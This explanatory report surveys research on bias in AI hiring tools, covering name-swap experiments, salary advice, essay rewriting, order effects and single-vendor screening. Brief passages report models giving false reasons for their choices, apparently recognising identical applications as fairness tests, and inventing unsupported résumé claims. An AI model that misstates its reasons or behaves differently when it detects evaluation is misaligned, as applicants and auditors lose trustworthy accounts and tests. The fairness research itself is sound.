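The gap between the man and the woman is two points. One point comes from judging, because the score for the same document falls from 80 to 79 when only the label changes. The other comes from writing, because only the document changes between the second and third rows. Both contributed in the real experiment, where models scored the same document differently when the researchers swapped the stated gender, and the wording of the résumés also affected the scores.

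The gap between men's and women's scores was close to zero when averaged over all 98 occupations. But in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women scored about 2.7% lower than men, and where more than 80% are women, women scored higher by about the same amount. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models mirror the labour market, penalising whichever gender is in the minority. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, since the average depends on which jobs researchers include.

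Human employers show a similar pattern, since the gender gaps that Kline and colleagues found at large US companies also cancelled out on average.

Carrasco Farré calls the differences small but points out that they can still change who gets through. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. If about half of all applicants passed, that would mean the two groups' average scores differed by roughly 0.12 standard deviations.

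*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reported that models in an earlier version of the experiments discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. The near-zero average in 2026 may reflect newer models or a different mix of jobs. The penalty in male-dominated work appeared both times, so it is less likely to be specific to one set of models.

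Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia, whom SMC España also consulted, considers the study high quality and mentions that its design was registered in advance. Elass's plan, registered in May 2024, lists gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes. Its public part doesn't mention comparing occupations by their share of women, so readers can't tell from it whether the researchers predicted the opposite gaps.

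The main experiment also let the models make up the applicants' careers, whereas real job seekers supply their own. When the researchers gave the models detailed information on education and experience, the differences in writing shrank, which fits what Wan and colleagues found about unsupported claims. But the bias in judging remained, even though the documents now contained more information about merit. Applicants can therefore reduce the differences in writing by giving the model plenty of facts, but they have no control over the bias in judging.

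A much smaller study suggests that bias in wording can occur without any difference in what a model recommends. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 suggest jobs for 24 imaginary Italian graduates under 35. The job titles did not differ significantly between men and women, but GPT-5 tended to describe women with adjectives about emotion and empathy, and men as strategic and analytical. With so few profiles, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in job titles.

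The researchers also gave 114 LinkedIn job advertisements to GPT-5 and had it describe an ideal candidate for each. It made 71% of the candidates men. All the candidates in human resources were women, and all those in operations, technical and manufacturing jobs were men. Ullasci and colleagues conclude that models amplify the bias in their training data, but they did not measure that data. A model could amplify bias by picking the more likely gender every time. If 70% of the people in an occupation are women, "woman" is the best single guess for each candidate, but a model that always makes this guess will describe only women.

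### Different advice about pay

Applicants also ask chatbots what salary to request. In the Bocconi study, models given the applicant's gender recommended on average 1.6% less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. When a first name indicated gender instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

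Older models had shown this less consistently. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), GPT-3.5 recommended significantly different pay for men's and women's names in only 4 of 28 occupations. With 28 tests, one or two such results would be likely by chance. Llama 3 recommended significantly different pay in 12 occupations, with less for women in 11 and more only for poets.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), the most detailed study of this kind, Harvard and MIT researchers Born, Curhan and Bowles first sent models 6,000 open-ended requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The requests described marketing managers, computer systems managers and management consultants aged 35 or 45. The models' salary targets were $2,408 higher on average for men than for women in otherwise identical requests.

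A second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, used 80,000 requests and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for men.

| Model | Higher target for men by |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15,915 |
| Average of all four models | $5,820 |

The other two models were GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap was ten times as large for one model as for another, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular user would get, and Born and colleagues advise against relying on it. GPT-5.4-mini also recommended less for women, whereas the larger GPT 5.4 had favoured them in the Bocconi test with names. The two studies used different tasks and jobs, so a result for one task or model version may not apply to another. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* even reported higher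 salary recommendations for women than for men.

Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate. The odds of a model ranking remote or hybrid work as more important were 2.3 times as high for women as for men. The figure for parental leave was similar, although none of the prompts mentioned children. The models ranked company shares, help with relocation and salary increases higher for men.

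To see whether these differences followed stereotypes, the researchers asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each item with a family's main earner or main carer. The more people associated an item with caring, the more the models tended to favour it for women, with a correlation of about .7.

Women on average may value flexible hours more than men do, but Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They add that these preferences partly reflect what women expect from employers and families. Such guesses are also easier to defend as reasonable for flexible hours than for pay. A woman who wants to work from home may be glad of the suggestion, but a lower salary target for the same job does not obviously help her. Instead of guessing, a model could ask what she wants.

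Each piece of advice would look sensible to the woman who received it, since she can't see what the model would have told a man. Research on aversive racism describes a similar problem, in which each decision can be defended and the pattern shows up only across many cases. But the researchers did not study how people respond to the advice, and someone who also checks a salary survey or asks a colleague in the same job may ignore the model's figure.

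### Whose application essays do models write?

Scholarship panels often ask for a personal essay, and essays reflected applicants' backgrounds long before chatbots existed. A. J. Alvero and colleagues (2021) analysed essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California. Household income was more strongly related to the content of the essays than to scores on the SAT, the US college admission test. A reader could therefore respond to an applicant's class through the essay, even without knowing anything else about the applicant's family.

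In *Large Language Models, Social Demography, and Hegemony* (2024), Alvero and colleagues compared human and machine-written application essays to see which applicants the machine-written ones resemble. The more than 150,000 human essays came from applicants to a large public university system and to an engineering programme at an elite private university. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more than 25,000 essays in response to the same questions. The researchers measured features of style, such as verb use. The machine-written essays varied less than the human ones and were most similar to those by male students from more privileged backgrounds.

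Unlike the Representative Bias Score, this comparison uses a large set of texts by real people from each group, so it is better evidence that a model's ordinary prose is closer to some groups' writing than to others'. But a machine-written essay can be closer to the essays of privileged men than to anyone else's and still not be much like any of them.

Later work by members of the same group suggests this is true. Jinsook Lee and colleagues (2025) compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university with essays from several models. Some prompts contained only the essay question, while others also described the applicant's sex, race, home area and whether their parents had been to college. Essays from both kinds of prompt differed clearly from human ones and were more like each other than like human writing. Describing the applicant barely made the essays more like those written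 by applicants from that group. A first-generation student who tells a model about her background may get an essay that mentions it but doesn't sound like her or her peers.

The tool could help or harm such a student. If reviewers reward the polished style that wealthier applicants already use, a model lets her write that way for little money. She would benefit further if the panel scored essays with a model that preferred machine-written text. But if the panel wants to learn how she thinks, a draft that removes what is unusual about her gives it less reason to choose her. Alvero and Lee compared texts, not decisions, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

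Résumés give some idea of what happens when many applicants use such tools. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three models rewrite real résumés from before ChatGPT to suit particular job advertisements, then ranked them by their similarity to the advertisement. Rewriting made competing résumés more alike. After one rewrite, more than half of the original top five in a pool of 20 were no longer in the top five. A completely random reordering would have displaced three-quarters of them on average.

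Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained material that the original résumé did not support. Removing or replacing the unsupported material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. The original ranking measured similarity to an advertisement rather than merit, so the new one did not necessarily favour worse candidates, but it depended much more on how the model had changed each résumé. An applicant who deletes a model's inventions could lose out to one who leaves them in.

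Human reviewers may react differently to the use of AI depending on who used it. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which two groups reviewed the same résumé under the name Emily or James, after being told that AI had helped write it. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. These are ratios, so the difference in percentage points could be small if few reviewers doubted James. One reviewer wrote that James had "just needed a bit of help putting it together".

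Applicants who write their own essays can still be suspected of using a language model. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven programs for detecting machine-written text on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they made very few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Those detectors are now several years old, but a panel that used one with a similar weakness would wrongly suspect many honest applicants from abroad.

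## Do models choose differently between equally qualified candidates?

Researchers can run a correspondence experiment on a language model by giving it the same application under two names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models, closely following the method that Kline and colleagues used on large US employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and judged every applicant separately, answering "yes" or "no" to whether that applicant should get a phone interview.

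Most pairs reveal nothing about bias, because the model gives both applicants the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The callback gap is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split into about 698 on each side. Chance would rarely move that count by more than 40, so a count of 953 is very strong evidence that the name mattered.

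The gap is close to the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. In relative terms, a white name raised an applicant's chance of success by about 2% with the model, compared with 9% with the employers.

The table shows the results for eight of the models, from oldest to newest. A positive number means the model favoured white names or men. Asterisks mark gaps that chance could explain.

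| Model | Applicants accepted | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 pp | +1.92 pp |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 pp* | −5.80 pp |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 pp | −1.85 pp |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 pp | −0.84 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 pp | −2.12 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 pp | −0.41 pp |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 pp* | +0.11 pp* |
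| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 pp | −0.67 pp |

Of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

Most of these gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.8 percentage points. It accepted about a quarter of all applicants, which works out to roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. The men's rate is just under four-fifths of the women's, low enough for a US court to find adverse impact.

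### Has newer training reversed the bias?

Gao and colleagues think post-training first pushed models past neutrality to favouring Black applicants and women, and then brought them closer to equal treatment as the methods improved. OpenAI's three models in the table fit this account, but some other models don't. Anthropic's small models went from no significant racial gap to a preference for Black names, although their preference for women shrank. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the experiment, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

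The researchers also report that models favouring white names tend to favour men, which would point to a common cause, but this pattern depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the other 12 models with both results, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about −0.07, so a model's racial gap barely predicts its gender gap.

The evidence for a reversal also comes from only that one 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo. It differed from its successors, but this doesn't show that models of its generation generally favoured white men. The later results are better supported because they cover 13 models from eight companies.

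All the models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off reasoning in OpenAI's newer ones. The models saw the job title, employer and location but not the job description. An employer would normally supply more information and might let the model reason before answering.

### The same model can favour either group

Other experiments have reached different conclusions. Some of them tested the same models, so newer training can't explain all of the disagreement. Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). All five gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

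Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback? Generative AI and Gender Bias*, gave six small models 332,044 real Indian job advertisements. For each one, a model had to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for an interview, without seeing a CV.

Two models appear both in one of these experiments and in the one by Gao and colleagues, and both changed direction.

| Model | Task | Result for women |
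|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Say yes or no to one applicant | 1.9 pp less likely to get a yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Score one résumé out of 100 | 0.45 points higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Say yes or no to one applicant | 0.8 pp more likely to get a yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" | Chosen 41% of the time |

Llama's results are easier to explain. The model was given only the job and the candidate's gender, without a CV, so its choices mostly reflected which jobs it associated with men and which with women. It tended to choose women for jobs that mentioned empathy or flexible hours, and men for jobs that mentioned supervision or night shifts. Other models gave more extreme results, with one choosing women 1.4% of the time and another 87.3%. Instructions about personality also had a large effect. Llama chose women 11% of the time when told to be disagreeable and more than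 95% of the time when told to be open to new experiences. Because the results vary so much, an employer can learn very little from them about how the model would treat two real applications.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's change of direction is harder to explain. Differences in the résumés or jobs may have caused it, or an update to the model between the two experiments. The type of answer could also matter, because scores can show a gap among applicants at any level, but when a model says yes to 91% of applicants, a gap can appear only among the weakest.

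Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. A Black name therefore raised women's scores by 0.16 points and lowered men's by 0.30. Averaged over both genders, the effect would be only about −0.07 points, so a researcher who looked only at race could easily conclude that the model had no racial bias.

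Differences of less than half a point out of 100 can matter near a cutoff. An employer who interviewed everyone scoring at least 80 would interview about 35% of applicants. An and colleagues estimate that, with this cutoff, GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would lower a Black man's chance of an interview by 1.4 percentage points and raise a Black woman's by 1.7.

A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The estimates averaged 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the versions differed in wording as well as name, since the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic".

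To separate the effect of names from that of descriptions, they mixed the two in 300 of the résumés. When the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models still available. The masculine descriptions raised it in all four. One of the three was a DeepSeek model. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a DeepSeek model, possibly a different version, selected women for interviews more often than men. An employer who checked only the interview decisions would have missed the difference in estimated pay.

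### Ranking and choosing between candidates

The best-known evidence that models favour white men comes from a different kind of model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Such a model can screen applications much as a search engine finds documents, ranking résumés by how closely their embeddings match the job description's. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models of this kind in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. According to the University of Washington, where the research took place, the models favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

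These percentages are shares of comparisons between groups, and some comparisons showed no significant difference. They don't measure how much a white name improved a candidate's chances, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that white applicants would get 85% of the jobs.

An embedding model also never writes a judgement that developers could mark as prejudiced, so they may have had little opportunity to change its rankings through the kind of post-training chatbots receive. Wilson and Caliskan found that document length and how common a name was in a large body of text also affected selection. A rare name could therefore change a résumé's position for reasons that have little to do with race, though the effect on the applicant would be the same.

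When language models choose between two full CVs, they tend to favour women. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 showed a significant preference for women.

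When the models instead scored each CV separately, women's advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant difference. The models may have treated gender as a tiebreaker when they had to choose. Similarly, Beattie's white participants gave white and minority candidates the same typical rating and then mostly chose the white ones.

Rozado's other tests confirm that the models were responding to gender. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen to 58.9%. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternating which label stood for the man, removed the gender difference. Without alternation, the models chose "Candidate A" slightly more often.

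The effect of occupation also varies between experiments. The models Rozado tested chose women more often than men in every occupation, and the preference was stronger where women made up more of the workforce. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the work by An and colleagues, also reports higher scores for women, both in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) reports that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. In the Bocconi study, however, the favoured gender depended on the job.

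Names also signal some races more clearly than others. Keita and colleagues added other clues, such as membership of a professional society, and asked four models to identify each candidate's group. The models correctly identified at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 8% of the white ones. For the other white candidates, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. An apparent preference for or against white people may therefore be a response to a visible minority identity compared with no clear identity.

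### Realistic details can make the gap larger

Most of these prompts were much shorter than an employer's would be. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

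The direction is the same as for most of the later models in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but the largest gap is several times the size of theirs. A short prompt may therefore understate how large the gap is in real use.

### Ties and the order of candidates

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found much less bias. The models rated applicants for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them. The researchers made 36 comparisons between groups, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

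When four job applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore show only that the models could detect that the applications were otherwise the same, not that they had learned to avoid racial bias.

When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models in an open question what a request had been for, the models described 89% of these sets of identical applications as tests of fairness or bias. To make the test less obvious, the researchers built other sets from applications that varied in quality but were equally good overall for each racial group. The models described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests, and racial differences in the rankings were still too small to distinguish from chance.

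Finding no gap is informative only if the method could have detected one, so the researchers tested theirs by adding artificial gaps of known size to some rankings. It measured a gap of 0.48 rank places where they had added 0.50, but it couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. With more job rankings, they later ruled out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. The results for loans and medical care are less precise.

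These results don't rule out the small gaps that Gao and colleagues found. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic job applications, with 40 names. A name can change a yes to a no only if the application is close to the model's cutoff. In the larger experiment, the two applicants in a pair received different answers in 2% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, so perhaps no more than two of the 12 applications would be close enough.

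Vohra and Ravikiran also report that their own experiment nearly produced a false result. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. A flaw in the schedule had given those names to weaker applications, and the difference disappeared after they corrected it.

A candidate's place in the list had a clearer effect than race. The first of four candidates gained 0.11 rank places on average, about twice the largest difference between groups, but the margin of error is wide enough that the two effects could be the same size. The effect of order was much stronger in Rozado's experiment, where models had to choose one of two candidates. They picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, which is 13.5 percentage points above an even split and almost twice the size of their preference for women. If an employer listed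 candidates alphabetically, an applicant called Adams would have an advantage over one called Young.

Some models favor the last candidate rather than the first. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested whether four models were ready to screen applicants in India. The models compared a stronger and a weaker résumé in both orders, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. When it came first, two picked it less than half the time. With four résumés, the best one was most likely to be chosen if it came last.

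Rozado's candidates were about equally qualified, while Roy and colleagues deliberately made one candidate stronger. The two experiments also used different models. Nobody has shown which of these differences reversed the effect, so an employer would have to test the model and instructions they use.

### Can models tell which candidate is better?

Choosing candidates at random would pass every test for group bias, but it would be a poor way to hire. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could recognise the better of two candidates. They started from 186 real job descriptions, generated a suitable résumé for each, and added or removed one, two or three relevant qualifications. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in signs of race and gender. The models could choose a candidate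 or decline to choose.

The table shows how often five of the models picked the better candidate. The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. The last column shows how often the models correctly declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Declined when equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
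| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Most mistakes were failures to choose. Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in 94% of the pairs it got wrong, so its good result on equal candidates partly reflects a habit of not choosing. Llama 3.1 8B instead picked the worse candidate in roughly 18% of unequal pairs, compared with about 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 8B also had the largest racial gap among the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, which is consistent with the idea that irrelevant details influence a model more when it is poor at judging merit.

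When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models generally chose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups. Some of the reasons the models gave were false. For example, a model might describe two candidates as equally qualified and then choose one for "better formatting", even though the résumés were formatted similarly.

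Real applications are harder to judge than these. When the researchers used anonymous résumés posted on Reddit, the models picked the better candidate about nine percentage points less often. Unlike employers, the tests also treat every qualification as equally important.

People can disagree about such cases too. Roy and colleagues built their résumés in a similar way and asked 15 experts whether each change made a candidate stronger or weaker. The experts gave the expected answer in about 80% of their judgements, even though the researchers had highlighted the changes. A model that disagrees with the intended answer when only one qualification has changed may not have made a serious mistake.

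Roy and colleagues also found that the type of answer affects whether a model responds to merit. For each of 14 jobs, they removed three required qualifications from a suitable résumé and had the models judge it again, repeating each judgement 20 times. The average score out of 100 fell in all 14 jobs for three of the models and in 13 for the fourth. But one of those models, Nemotron-3-Ultra, shortlisted the weaker résumé less often than the original in only two jobs. If a yes-or-no answer can hide the loss of three required qualifications, it can also hide the effect of a name. This is another reason the experiment by Gao and colleagues may have missed some of the bias.

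On average, names from India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference to scores or shortlisting, but individual scores could differ greatly. One résumé for a software job scored 85 under both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy". After two qualifications were removed, it scored 55 as Nadar and 78 as Duraisamy. In another case, the candidate whose surname suggested a disadvantaged group scored 23 points higher. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so they are better evidence that scores are erratic than that the models are biased by caste. Erratic scoring may still harm the applicant who scores 55 as much as bias would.

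### From job applications to scholarship files

None of these experiments used scholarship or university admission files, and the models tested are older than the strongest ones now available. The closest evidence on scholarships is indirect. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models selected students, and both the size and direction of the bias differed between versions of a model. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models deciding who should get access to something showed preferences based on academic status and geographic origin.

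Scholarship files may leave more room for such preferences than applications for entry-level jobs. A panel often has to judge promise, which is harder to check than whether someone knows a programming language. The files also contain more clues about background, such as the applicant's school, home region and referees. *Prestige over merit* cites an earlier experiment in which models judging economics papers favoured authors from elite institutions. If a model reacts the same way to an applicant's school, changing only the applicant's name would not reveal that bias. A useful test would also swap the school and the region while leaving the marks and essays unchanged.

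## What happens in real hiring when software screens the applicants?

Name-swap experiments can show whether a model reacts to a name, but real applicants differ in many other ways. Software that ignores names may still respond to something that is more common in one group. A recruiter then acts on the software's recommendation, and may correct its bias or add to it. If many employers buy the same product, an applicant who gets a low score at one company may also get a low score at others.

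Vendors of hiring software rarely let outsiders study their records. One exception is the American company pymetrics, which gave researchers data and kept no right to edit or veto the results. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics software scored every application.

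The software scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 online games, which were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. It was not a language model and did not read CVs. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the play of at least 50 people already doing the job from that of random people in its database. The program then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers usually rejected the others without looking at them.

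### How big a gap counts as adverse impact?

Auditors can apply the four-fifths rule, the US threshold for adverse impact, to hiring records without matched applicants. Suppose the software recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = 45% / 60% = 0.75

A ratio below 0.8 counts only if the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the example, with 100 applicants in each group, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so it counts. With 20 in each group and the same rates, it would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it would not count.

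The result also depends on which applications the auditor combines. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, imagines software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
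|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.92 |

The finance job has adverse impact against Black applicants, but the combined figures pass the test. The warehouse's higher rate doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined all the company's positions and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they combined the positions. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the test for adverse impact to each job, so they then examined positions separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race.

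| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The middle row includes every application to those positions, even the successful ones. The extra recommendations in the last row amount to about 7% of all applications by Black applicants and 4% of those by Asian applicants.

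Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so biases in opposite directions probably did not cancel out much, unlike in the warehouse example. More likely, the many positions with small gaps hid the smaller number with large gaps.

The software had no access to names, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each program. The gaps must therefore have come from how people played the games. One possible cause is the choice of employees used to train the program. If most of them came from one group that tended to play differently, the program could favour that group's style of play even if it had nothing to do with the job.

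But the records contain no measure of how well applicants would have done the work, so some of the gaps might reflect a real requirement of the job. In addition, about 60% of applicants did not state their race. The findings are good evidence of bias in results, but they can't show that the software treated equally good candidates differently.

### Rejection by every employer

Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the average rate, the chance of being rejected by all four would be 0.42⁴, or about 3%, and the chance of being rejected by all ten would be less than one in 5,000. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate instead of the average. They found more people with no recommendations than independent decisions would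 produce, however many positions people had applied to.

The company stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant for most of a year. It also used 42 of its programs for more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers that shared a program could get the same score from both while believing that each had judged them separately.

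To see whether some people would be rejected everywhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its programs. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers also limited the simulation to positions that each person might plausibly have considered. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

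Bommasani and colleagues also examined the applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US companies, and found no more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But Kline's invented applicants were meant to be equally good, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so several employers might reject the same person for good reasons even if each used its own method. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

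*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises another objection. In its example, 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Even if all the firms use the same ranking, rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all, because each firm hires the best of the candidates who remain. Ten people will be without a job whatever ranking the firms use. This objection is less convincing for software with a fixed pass mark, like that of pymetrics, because the pass mark does not fall when stronger candidates take other jobs.

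### Different scores for the same CV

A pymetrics program always gives the same score for the same game results, but some other products are less consistent. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, by creating ten identical job listings and ten test candidates with the same CV. The group's report, *Humanless Resources?*, says both products gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected.

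Random differences don't favour any group, but they make bias harder to detect. An applicant who changed the name on a CV and got a lower score would have to repeat the test many times to tell whether the name was the cause.

Both products also scored a CV written by ChatGPT higher than one written by a person, even though ChatGPT's version left out the names of employers and universities. Self-preference could be part of the reason, since Talenteria uses OpenAI's technology for at least some tasks. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT based its CV on the wording of the job description. Pagan and colleagues found that models favour applications that closely match the advertisement, whoever wrote them. The test shows that these problems can occur in products on the market, but it covered too few kinds of job (two) to show how common they are.

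### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Guidance on hiring software often recommends that a person check its output, which helps only if the person notices and corrects bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this, using 528 participants in the United States recruited online.

Participants had four minutes to read the résumés of five male job candidates and choose three to interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to another group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

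The researchers created the recommendations, but participants believed they came from AI. For the moderate level of bias, they copied the strength of real embedding models' preference for white candidates, and either kept or reversed its direction. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates rather than one.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
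|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without recommendations, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched them, with no statistically significant difference. Participants resisted extremely biased recommendations a little more, but still mostly followed them. Even among participants who thought them poor, recommendations that always favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs reduced the chance of choosing two white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

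The four suitable candidates were about equally good, however, so participants lost nothing by using the software's recommendation as a tiebreaker. The experiment does not show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because software recommended someone else. The participants also were not making real hires, and most had little or no hiring experience. Still, many real decisions are close enough for a tiebreaker to matter.

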